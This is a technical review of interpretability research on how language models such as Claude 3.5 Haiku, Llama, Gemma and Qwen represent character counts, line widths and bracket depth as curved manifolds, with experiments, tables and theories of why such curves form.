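A single head of this kind gives a crude estimate, but the heads have different values of s and r, so their outputs change at different points in the line. Each head writes along almost a single direction, and the curve appears only in their sum. If three heads switch on one after another, each along its own axis, the sum moves from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), then to (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), tracing a bent path of straight pieces. A single head couldn't produce the curve from these inputs, because its output is a weighted average of vectors that don't yet contain it.

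Heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure, but they also read the estimate from layer 0, so their outputs are already curved, and they sharpen the result. To measure accuracy, the researchers took the count whose probe responded most strongly to the heads' combined output. Five heads in layer 0 gave an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the two layers together gave 0.97. The probes for neighbouring counts kept becoming more distinct through layer 3. The account leaves out the MLPs because attention has about four times as much effect on the count, according to the archival version of Gurnee and colleagues' study. It is therefore a good approximation but not a full description.

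Haiku seems to compute the width of each finished line in a similar way, at the newline that ends it. Some of the heads are different, probably because heads that attend to the last newline by default need a different rule when the current token is itself a newline. It is unclear how Haiku combines the widths of several lines. It could use the largest width or a moving average that favours recent lines.

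### Boundary heads

The model then compares the count with the line width, using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. The query comes from the current token, which holds the count i, and the key comes from an earlier newline, which holds the width k of the line it ended.

As with depth, a dot product couldn't match the two numbers if the model stored each of them along a line, because the score would always be higher for a wider line. On a circle, the head can rotate one number relative to the other. If each character is a step of 2 degrees and the head rotates the count forward by 5 characters, the score is proportional to

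cos(2° × (k − i − 5)),

which is highest when exactly 5 characters are left, whatever the width.

Haiku's curve has more dimensions than a circle, but its boundary heads rotate it in the same way. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is still only about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices raise the similarity to almost 1 and pair each count with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such structure. The curve also ripples, for reasons covered in the next section, so a count is slightly similar to some widths far from its match, but the softmax suppresses these weaker scores. The same method should work for other separators, such as the vertical bars in a table, because a head's output weights copy the kind of separator independently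 of the comparison.

One boundary head isn't enough to tell precisely how many characters are left in a line. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe has nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters left and again between 15 and 20. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost along one direction, but their sum traces an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, which account for 92% of the variance among the vectors for characters left. Similar groups of about three heads appear at several layers.

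The researchers repeated their two interventions on this smaller subspace. As before, deleting it had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the number of characters left at the end of the aluminum prompt changed the probability of a newline as expected. The threshold was 10 characters, since the model has to fit a space, "aluminum" and a period.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

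About 90% of the way through its layers, Haiku represents both the number of characters left in the line and the length of the word it is likely to write next. For each quantity, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors at every value from 1 to 15, using the length of the true next word in place of the length of the word the model predicted. The two sets of averages lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces and were only slightly curved.

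This arrangement makes the decision simple. With one number on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis, a diagonal line separates the words that fit from the ones that don't. In the three-dimensional space the researchers plotted, the boundary is a plane. If the model instead stored both numbers along the same direction, their sum would be the same for a 3-letter word with 7 characters left as for a 7-letter word with 3 characters left, although only the first word fits.

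The researchers tested the plane on real text, and it predicted whether a newline came next with an AUC of 0.91. This means that, 91% of the time, a random token followed by a newline scores higher than a random token that isn't. Some of the errors come from reducing the model to three dimensions, and others from Haiku's own wrong guesses about the next word. The researchers say that the full mechanism must be more complicated, partly because many words consist of several tokens.

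The dictionary features show the same decision. On the aluminum prompt, the feature with the most influence on the output is active when the next word would overflow the line. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features are active only when the next word would barely fit, and they have the opposite effect. Some also make long tokens less likely in general. This helps if the model wrongly predicts a newline, because the next word must then be short enough to fit on the line.

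When Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a prompt, Haiku's next-token probabilities were quite different from those at the end of the wrapped line. This suggests that Haiku doesn't use a more general mechanism, which would move the probability of every word that is too long to fit to the newline and keep the other words' probabilities in the same proportions.

The count is still useful after a line ends. If a line stopped 9 characters before the limit, the next word was probably at least 9 characters long, since a shorter one would have fitted. Haiku has a family of features that represent how much room was left on the line that just ended.

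### An illusion made from two characters

If this account is right, text that draws the counting heads away from the newline should disturb the line-break prediction. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such text by checking what else these heads attend to. In git diffs, which list changes to source code, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to `@@` instead. The text of interest in a diff can begin mid-line, after `@@`, so counting from there makes sense.

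The researchers then inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt, where it has no meaning, while keeping the line lengths the same. The heads now attended to `@@` as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break. To check whether any stray characters would do this, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately and left it as the top prediction. Half of the strings repeated a single character, which made no clear difference. The few strings with a large effect were mostly code delimiters, including `>>`, `}}`, `;|` and `||`.

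The strings that drew the most attention away from the newline tended to have the largest effect on the prediction. This correlation doesn't rule out other effects of unusual punctuation, but Gurnee and colleagues predicted the effect of `@@` from the attention heads before testing it. A stray bracket in a comment misled Gao and colleagues' sparse model in a similar way. In both cases, a head responds to a symbol that matters in code but not where it appears.

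The illusion also appears when Haiku compares the lengths of two lines directly. When one line contained `@@`, Haiku tended to judge that line as shorter, regardless of the order of the answer choices. If the text after `@@` was longer than the other line, Haiku chose the other line as shorter, so it seems to measure from the marker onward.

### The same curve in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction at the end of a line contained a newline.

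Model size did not predict the scores well. The four versions of GPT-2 scored between 12.3% and 19.7%. Pythia-410M scored 63.8%, although it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, and Pythia-160M scored 36.1%. Gemma 2 models scored 71.1% to 78.1%, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters scored 60.7% to 67.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more than scale, although they didn't test this.

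They then fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer of seven models and ran PCA on the centroids at the layer with the best fit.

| Model | Best layer | R² of linear probe | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
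| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The results differ from Anthropic's in two ways. In Haiku the probe was already accurate after layer 1, but none of the seven open models had its best layer among the first two. The open models' curves also needed fewer dimensions. Three components held at least 93.9% of the variance in every open model except GPT-2, whereas Haiku's curve needed six for 95%. The fourth to sixth components usually had a less regular shape. An earlier page, Sinii (2026), *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, also mentions differences from Anthropic's results, but it is an unfinished draft with placeholder text instead of a list of them, so it adds no findings.

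The basic pattern was otherwise similar. In models that could do the task, the centroids formed a smooth curve in order of count. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, sparse features peaked at counts across almost the whole range, and the space they spanned contained nearly all the curve. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their connection to position. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem and understood their features only after testing them on text wrapped at known widths.

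Sinii and Balagansky also fitted a period to the rotation in the first two components. It was about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, so the curve makes roughly one turn over the 150 characters they tested. The fitted period may depend on the choice of 150, because PCA on a smooth curve of limited length tends to produce a bend that spans the whole range. These models therefore don't necessarily store the count on a circle with a period of 155. The measurements are correlational, and Sinii and Balagansky didn't look for boundary heads.

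### Counting down in Llama

Evidence for heads of that kind in an open model comes from a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a set length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model was almost always exact for lengths below 11 words, and its median error at 24 words was less than 4.

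The prompt gives the target sentence length as a number followed by the token `-word`. Replacing the vector at `-word` with the vector from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence made the model much more likely to produce the final word early when the replacement was made between about layer 4 and layer 18. After layer 18 it had almost no effect, so later tokens must have received the length by then. In layer 18, three heads had noticeable outputs from `-word`. One was most active early in the sentence, one from the middle and one at the very end, so their combined output rose smoothly and peaked just before the target length.

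The same heads also work with a length that the prompt never states. In a prompt with two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third string will have that length too. It stores each string's length at the closing delimiter. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the vectors at the delimiters of 30- to 50-character strings with those from 10- to 24-character strings, the model usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The heads' keys for string length and queries for current position lay on two similar curves, with each length closest to the matching position, much as in Haiku's boundary heads.

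The researchers then searched ordinary text for places where the output of layer 18 resembled its output near the end of a counted sentence. They found them near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, lines of haiku and the cells of text tables. This suggests that the model has a general operation for counting toward a limit and reuses it for line breaks. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The team identified the heads by the size of their outputs and didn't test whether the model could still count with those heads deleted.

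### Training the shape of the count

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the account in another way. If a model counts characters with a clean helix, then training it to have a cleaner helix should improve its line breaks, even if the training never scores its predictions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and ran a parallel experiment on months of the year.

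Todd and colleagues measured how many characters too early Llama first predicted a newline, allowing for the length of the next word. The average over widths up to 300 was 13.5 characters, partly because a minority of breaks came 40 to 100 or more characters short of the limit. As in Sinii and Balagansky's study, a linear probe for the count was best at layer 5, and three components held 96.8% of the variance among the centroids. Two of them rotated with the count, and the third rose almost steadily. Deleting these three directions raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random directions had no effect. So Llama uses this subspace to place line breaks.

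The target for a count v was the point

(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155),

scaled and rotated to match the model's existing curve. The researchers trained a small adapter, which adds a low-rank correction to the weights of layers 0 to 5, on text wrapped at widths of 20 to 150. The loss had one term for the distance between each count's centroid and its target point, and another that pushed the scatter of single tokens around their centroid toward half its original size. Neither term depended on what the model predicted. For comparison, they trained an identical adapter in the ordinary way, to predict the next token.

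Training only the geometry cut the average error to 7.3 characters, and ordinary training cut it to 4.6. Most of the difference came from passages with only one to three earlier lines to learn the width from. With five or more lines, the two adapters' average errors were within about 0.4 characters of each other.

The helix itself deserves only part of the credit. The researchers tried several other targets, all without any loss on the predictions.

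| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| The model's own centroids, spread further apart | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The circle without the rising coordinate | 8.2 |
| The count itself, by regression on a probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Correct next token (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

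Regression on the count produced 5.6 of the 6.2 characters of improvement, so most of the benefit came from making the count easier to read, and the helical shape added a little. Ordinary training gave the best line breaks but hardly changed the helix. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance among single tokens in the original model, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after training on the geometry.

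Two further tests show that the helix does not fully describe what changed. When Todd and colleagues copied only the three helix coordinates from a trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. The result was the same for both adapters. Deleting the helix coordinates, which came from probes, had little effect at widths within the training range, unlike deleting the three principal components. The directions in which probes find a clean helix apparently differ slightly from those Llama uses, a problem that also arose with the depth probes on small transformers.

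The helix describes counts beyond 150 characters poorly. Over counts from 20 to 300, it explained only 18% of the variance in the original model and 34% after training on the geometry, because the curve doesn't make a second turn in those three dimensions. Training on the geometry also slightly lowered accuracy on other tasks, from 65.4% to 62.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.5% to 49.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary training left both scores nearly unchanged.

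## Why a bounded count becomes a curve

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count on a rippled curve in about six dimensions, and several open models use a smoother curve in about three. A single direction or 150 separate ones could hold the same numbers. One explanation is that the curve uses the fewest dimensions that still let the network use the count. Another is that the statistics of the training text produce the curve, whether or not it is useful to the network.

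### Capacity against resolution

A residual stream vector carries much besides the count, and the rest acts as noise to a layer that reads only the count. For that layer to distinguish 41 from 42, their vectors must differ by more than the noise. The table shows how long the longest vector must be, for a character count from 0 to 150 and for a depth from 0 to 10, if neighbouring values are at least one unit apart. Lengths are measured from the middle of the code.

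| Code | Dimensions | Longest vector, 0 to 150 | Longest vector, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1 | 75 | 5 |
| One circle | 2 | 24 | 1.8 |
| Two circles | 4 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Separate directions | One per value | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the two-circle code, as the value runs through its range, its position goes round one circle once and round a second circle several times (seven for the long range, three for the short one). Together the two motions trace a single closed curve with ripples. For 151 values, adding the second circle makes the vectors one-fifth as long.

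Long vectors cause problems in a transformer. A count that needed a length of 75 would dominate the residual stream, and layer normalization would then shrink it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that when normalization projects a straight line onto a sphere, the line covers at most half a turn. Dividing that among 151 values leaves about 1.2 degrees per step. Dimensions are also limited. Many researchers think networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them almost orthogonal directions, which is called superposition. Reserving 150 dimensions for one count would leave less room for other features.

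If this argument is right, a shorter range should need fewer dimensions, and in Haiku it does. Gurnee and colleagues tracked the number of characters left in the line up to 40 and found that its representation lies mostly in two dimensions. Near the end of the network, where this count matters only up to about 15, the curve is almost straight. They attribute both results to the smaller range.

### Ringing

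The similarity between two values' vectors falls as the values get further apart, but squeezing the count into a few dimensions makes it partly rise again at larger distances. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in signal processing. They found it in Haiku's average vectors for each count, in the probe weights and in the directions of the sparse features.

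A small example shows where it comes from. Take eight values arranged in a circle, so that the last is next to the first. Suppose each vector should have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the rest. Similarity here means the dot product. These numbers form an 8 × 8 matrix in which every row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sines and cosines that go round the circle k times, and in this case the eigenvalues are

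1 + cos(2πk/8),

which gives 2, 1.707, 1, 0.293 and 0 for k = 0 to 4. The values for k = 1, 2 and 3 each occur twice, once for the sine and once for the cosine.

To fit the vectors into fewer dimensions with the least squared error in the similarities, one keeps the largest eigenvalues and drops the others. Keeping k = 0, 1 and 2 takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 dimensions, and the similarity between values s steps apart becomes

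[2 + 2(1.707) cos(2πs/8) + 2 cos(4πs/8)] / 8.

| Steps apart | Target | 3 dimensions (k ≤ 1) | 5 dimensions (k ≤ 2) | 7 dimensions (k ≤ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.927 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.052 | −0.052 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.177 | 0.073 | 0 |

In five dimensions, the similarity drops below zero at three steps and rises again on the far side of the circle. Three dimensions give a plain circle plus a constant, and the similarity falls all the way to the far side, but neighbours are hard to tell apart (0.552 against 0.677). Seven dimensions reproduce the target exactly. Ringing therefore results from fitting a sharp peak into too few dimensions, which leaves out the high frequencies that would have cancelled the bumps.

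The same trade-off appears inside Haiku. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity between counts becomes more sharply peaked and the secondary bumps grow higher.

Gurnee and colleagues also produced ringing without any matrix algebra. They simulated 100 particles on a unit sphere in six dimensions, numbered in a circle so that 100 is next to 1. Each particle attracted the six on either side of it in the numbering, a width that roughly matches the error of their probes on Haiku, and repelled all the others. The particles settled into a rippled curve, and a plot of their similarities showed two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more and increased the ringing. In three dimensions the curve looked like the seam of a baseball.

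The simulation makes it more plausible that gradual training could find such a curve, since the simulation never computes an eigenvector. But the researchers chose the forces, so it can't explain why a network would represent neighbouring values similarly and all other values distinctly.

### Sliding the curve along itself

Some rippled curves are more useful than others. In the five-dimensional example, the vector for value j is

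(0.5, 0.653 cos 45°j, 0.653 sin 45°j, 0.5 cos 90°j, 0.5 sin 90°j).

Rotating the middle pair of coordinates by 45 degrees and the last pair by 90 degrees takes the vector for any j to the vector for j + 1. A single matrix therefore moves every point one step along the curve.

Haiku's boundary heads need a matrix like this because each head has to pair every count with a slightly larger width using only one query matrix and one key matrix. If the eight values above were counts and widths, each count's query, shifted forward one step, would score 0.927 against the width one larger and 0.552 against that width's two neighbors. The curves from the particle simulation generally don't allow this, because no single linear matrix maps each bend onto the next.

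Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested how close Haiku's curve is to one built from sines and cosines. Fourier components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The gap could come from the widening steps at high counts, which a pure Fourier code does not have.

They also argue that a single direction would make the comparison impossible, because a head would multiply the count by the width. This seems too strong, since the residual stream also has components that barely change from token to token, and a head can use them as a constant. With a query of (i, 1) and a key of (1, −k), where i is the count and k is the width, the dot product is i − k. That is enough to detect an almost full line, since the count should never exceed the width.

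A line, even with a constant, can't produce a score that peaks at one value and falls off on both sides. A head needs such a peak when the earlier tokens include values both larger and smaller than the one it must match. This need is the better reason for a curve when matching brackets by depth. For Haiku's line breaks, the need to tell 150 values apart is probably a better reason than the comparison itself.

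### Curves that any ordered data would give

The close Fourier fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because principal component analysis tends to produce waves from any smooth ordered data. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) maps members of the 2005 US House of Representatives by how similarly they voted in roll calls, which produces a horseshoe-shaped curve. Such a curve requires only that similarity fade with distance, for example exponentially, so it doesn't show that the voting itself had a curved pattern.

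Neuroscientists have found that smooth data can produce sine-shaped principal components even when there is no underlying oscillation, which *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes as "phantom oscillations". Each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The Fourier construction above follows the same pattern.

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) reports a control that answers part of this worry. Its method looks for a projection of a model's vectors that matches a proposed shape. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the mismatch rose sharply, so the method doesn't simply find shapes in noise. But shuffling also destroys the order of the values, so the control can't distinguish a curve that the model uses from one that any ordered quantity would produce. The better evidence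 that Haiku uses its curves is that the query and key matrices line them up at an offset, and that replacing one count with another moves the line break.

### Distances along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distance on such a curve means. They treat a quantity as a set of values with a distance d between any two, and assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity of the vectors is a decreasing function g(d²). For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine, which for small d is about −2g′(0)d². Small steps in the quantity therefore become proportional steps along the curve, and adding them up gives

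length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × distance in the quantity.

The curve can bend however it likes and still work as a ruler, as long as one measures along it.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colours, dates and years. In GPT-2 small, the vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve almost perfectly in order, but recent years were further apart than the formula gives for evenly spaced years. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, gave a nearly straight relationship with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after even spacing had failed, so the result describes the model's spacing rather than predicting it.

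They also suggest that a curve bends because the next layer applies linear projections to its input. From a straight line, these projections can produce only linear functions of the value z. If the curve has coordinates proportional to z, z² and z³, a projection can produce any cubic function of z, including one that is high in the middle of the range and low at both ends.

### Statistics of the training text

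Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive curves without giving the network any use for them. They start from word embedding models, simple programs that give each word one fixed vector, based only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown that these vectors follow the largest eigenvectors of a matrix whose entry for words i and j is roughly

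log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. For the months, the entry depends mostly on how many months lie between the two. The matrix then has the same shifted rows as the eight-value example, and the embeddings have to be sines and cosines.

If the entries fall off with distance Δ as exp(−Δ/σ), scaled so that half a year is 1, the n-th wave has amplitude √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)). For σ = 1, the second wave has about 27% as much variance as the first, and the third about 12%. The slowest wave produces the circle, and the faster ones add ripples. A version for ranges with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve. Both predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models.

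Karkada and colleagues also deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia matrix, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that depend on the season. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, and these co-occurrences keep the months in their places on the circle. Number words, which have no season, could not restore the circle.

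Other work also suggests this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks' representations of words that tend to occur together formed clusters and cycles, especially when training penalized large weights.

This theory is harder to apply to a hidden count than to a month, because no word means "42 characters into the line" and so there are no co-occurrences to tabulate. Karkada and colleagues also say that their derivation doesn't cover how a large model adjusts its vectors to the context, which is how every hidden count gets into the residual stream. The theory might extend to counts if one compared contexts by what tends to follow them.

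### Predictions as the source of geometry

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares contexts by how probable they make each state of a hidden process. If such a process generates the text, the best predictor has to track these probabilities, and with N states it takes N − 1 numbers to specify them. If the process consists of separate parts, a network can track each part in its own subspace and use far fewer dimensions.

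The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from five such parts, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Each token was one of 432 symbols, with nothing to indicate the parts. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the parts separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. Eleven dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the trained network. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking inaccurate, networks still dropped to about 10 dimensions early in training and used more only later.

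This account explains why Haiku keeps the characters left and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, as Bassi and Tomar note. It fits the curve less well. If a network's estimate of the count were exact, it would put all its probability on one state, and the vectors for 150 counts would be 150 equally distant points, which is the code with separate directions. But Haiku's estimate is typically off by several characters. If the vector spreads its probability over neighbouring counts, the vectors for 41 and 42 overlap and those for 41 and 90 don't. This is the same pattern of similarity as in the ringing example, and compressing the vectors would give a rippled curve.

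In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that the closeness of two vectors that feed a softmax should be judged by how similar their output probabilities are, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than by ordinary distance. Halfway along the straight path in this geometry between a context that calls for "Paris" and one that calls for "Berlin", the model favours words that suit both, such as "the", and both city names lose probability. Likewise, the midpoint between the vectors for depths 2 and 4 would not have to produce the predictions for depth 3.

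There is some evidence that a model's activations and output probabilities have similar geometry. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) derived distances from each and found that the two sets of distances resembled each other much more than either resembled distances in flat space.

### Curves or separate features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the older view that a representation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, each with its own direction. They prove that if such a list exists and its features occur in all combinations, no other equally economical list describes the same vectors. They also trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features found by the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a match in every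 larger autoencoder.

This is an argument against treating all dictionary features as arbitrary cuts through a curve. But the proof doesn't apply to features that each cover part of a count's range. It requires features to appear in all combinations, and a feature for counts near 10 never occurs with one for counts near 100. Peng and colleagues' experiments with hierarchies covered prefixes, geography and species, so how a count behaves remains an open question.

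### What this means for ten brackets

With only eleven possible depths, the capacity argument is much weaker, because a network has enough dimensions for any of the codes. How the network uses depth matters more than how compactly it stores it. A threshold on one direction is enough to decide whether anything is still open, or to choose between `]` and `]]`, as in the sparse Python model. To find the earlier opener at the same depth, an attention head needs a score that peaks at that depth, and the shallow arc that Yao and colleagues designed by hand provides one in two dimensions.

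How often each value occurs also affects the curve's shape. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that when features differ in importance or frequency, their regular arrangement in small networks deforms gradually and then changes abruptly to a different shape, and that correlated features sometimes merge. Most tokens in code are at shallow depths, so separating depth 8 from depth 9 barely reduces training loss. One would therefore expect the steps between depths to shrink as depth grows, much as distant years are squeezed together in GPT-2.

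The accounts differ most clearly about depth 0. If only the gap between two depths mattered, as it does for months, every step from one depth to the next would be the same size. For eleven evenly spaced values, the exponential fall-off that fits months and years would put at most about 62% of the variance among the average vectors on the first principal component. Bassi and Tomar measured more than 90% for bracket depth in Gemma 2 and Qwen3. They found depth 0 far from the rest, and depths 2 to 10 pointing in almost the same direction. A smoother fall-off could also exceed 62%, but it would not set depth 0 apart from the other depths.

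Depth 0 stands out when depths are compared by what can come next. In a Dyck string with a maximum depth of 10, the legal next tokens are the same at every depth except 0 and 10, apart from the type of closer, which depends on the top of the stack. Code has no fixed maximum, so only depth 0 is an exception. By this reasoning, vectors near the output should fall into two groups, one with nothing open and one with something open. Any finer ordering by depth should appear in earlier layers, where attention heads still have to find the matching bracket.

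## Depth, indentation and table position in open models

Researchers have studied bracket depth in large models less than the character count in a line. Bassi and Tomar asked whether depth and three other quantities form similar curves in three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 with 2.6 and 9.2 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B.

For depth, they used 3,000 sequences containing mixed brackets, half synthetic and half from The Stack, a large collection of source code. For indentation, they used 3,000 Python samples from The Stack. For table position, they generated 2,000 tables in Markdown, a plain-text format that separates cells with vertical bars, and labelled each token with its row and column. For order of magnitude, they used numbers in 5,000 samples of web text, where 7 has order 0 and 4,200 has order 3. For each layer, they trained a probe on 4,000 tokens and tested it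 on 1,000. The table gives the best test score and, in brackets, the layer where it occurred.

| Quantity | Values | Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | Qwen3-4B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53.8% (2) | 52.5% (6) | 57.3% (2) |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94.3% (12) | 94.7% (18) | 94.4% (24) |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98.3% (12) | 99.6% (24) | 99.2% (16) |
| Table row | 0–14 | 74.6% (16) | 82.1% (22) | 80.3% (22) |
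| Order of magnitude (R²) | 0–8 | 0.54 (16) | 0.55 (0) | 0.69 (2) |

The next table shows how many principal components account for 90% of the variance among the centroids, and the highest twist score of any attention head. The twist score measures how much a head's query matrix rearranges the distances between centroids.

| Quantity | Components for 90% | Twist, Gemma-2-2B | Twist, Gemma-2-9B | Twist, Qwen3-4B |
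|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table column | 1 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Table row | 1–4 | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

The representation of order of magnitude was the least ordered. Its centroids followed no clear sequence in the plots, and none of the 20 sparse features that varied most with it rose or fell steadily at any layer examined.

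### One axis for depth, and one outlier

In the middle and later layers of all three models, the first principal component of the depth centroids explains more than 90% of their variance. Bassi and Tomar interpret this component as a one-dimensional curve like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But its large share of the variance could come mostly from the gap between the centroid for depth 0 and the nearly parallel centroids for depths 2 to 10.

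A single distant point can produce a dominant first component. Suppose the centroids for depths 1 to 10 are all 1 unit apart from one another, so they have no order, and the centroid for depth 0 lies 7 units from their average, in a direction orthogonal to the differences among them. The first component then explains 91% of the variance but indicates only whether a bracket is open.

The deeper centroids may still differ usefully. Residual stream vectors usually share a large common component, so two centroids can have a cosine close to 1 even when a later layer uses the small difference between them. Subtracting the overall mean before comparing them would show whether depths 2 to 10 keep their order.

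The sparse features are better evidence for a graded code. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, more than two-thirds of the 20 features that varied most with depth were selective. Bassi and Tomar plot three examples: one active at depth 0, one that rises steadily with depth, and one that peaks at the maximum. A rising feature needs more than a yes-or-no signal, so the model's vectors at depth 2 and depth 10 must differ at least slightly. However, the depth-0 feature isn't specific to brackets. It and three other features that mostly respond to a value of 0 were also among the top features for other quantities. Bassi and Tomar think these features mark the beginning of a structure.

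Similar yes-or-no signals appear in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weight matrices into subcomponents. Two subcomponents of a layer-2 attention output seem to be active whenever a left delimiter is unclosed. They respond most to angle brackets, but also to round, curly and square ones.

### Does the token supply the depth?

Bassi and Tomar argue that the geometry of depth is simple because a token's identity determines its depth. They say the embedding layer already puts each bracket in the right place, so attention heads only have to read the result. As evidence, they cite the low twist scores and the first component's share, which never fell below 65% to 78% at any layer.

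The embedding of `(` is the same vector in `f(` as in `f(g(h(`, so it can't determine the nesting depth on its own. If depth ranges from 0 to 10 and includes the current token, an opener rules out only depth 0 and a closer only depth 10. Other tokens give statistical hints about depth, but these don't distinguish depth 6 from depth 7.

The data could explain why the centroids line up as early as the embedding layer, where each centroid is just the average embedding of the tokens that occur at that depth. Real code rarely nests deeply, as Jiang found in Python, so the tokens at large depths probably come almost entirely from the synthetic sequences. If those sequences use the same few bracket tokens at every depth, their averages will be nearly identical regardless of the model. Depth 0 would include ordinary code, which has a much larger vocabulary, so its centroid would differ from the others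 before any layer had computed depth. Running the analysis separately on the real code and the synthetic sequences would test this.

The probe scores also give little support to a precise depth code, since accuracy fell from near-perfect on training tokens to between 53% and 57% on new ones. Bassi and Tomar compare the scores on new tokens with 9%, the accuracy of guessing evenly among 11 depths. But if some depths are much more common than others, always guessing the most common one would score well above 9%. They also caution that the depth geometry is subject to the same token shortcuts as the probes. A probe restricted to bracket tokens would remove many of these shortcuts.

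The synthetic sequences also always close with `)`, whatever the opener was, a flaw Bassi and Tomar call minor. After `([{)` the label is depth 2, but a model that has learned to match bracket types may treat `)` as an error and `{` as still open. This doesn't matter if the model only counts brackets, but if it finds the matching opener, the labels in up to half of the data may not describe the depth it computes.

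### Indentation

A Python line normally begins with its indentation, and tokenizers built for code usually merge a run of spaces into one token. A single token near the start of the line therefore gives the indentation level, whereas no bracket token gives the depth. The model then needs only an attention head that copies the level to the rest of the line. This makes indentation a better candidate than depth for a quantity that depends on token identity, although Bassi and Tomar classify the two the other way round. It would also explain why all three models reach about 94%, in layers between 43% and 67% of the way through.

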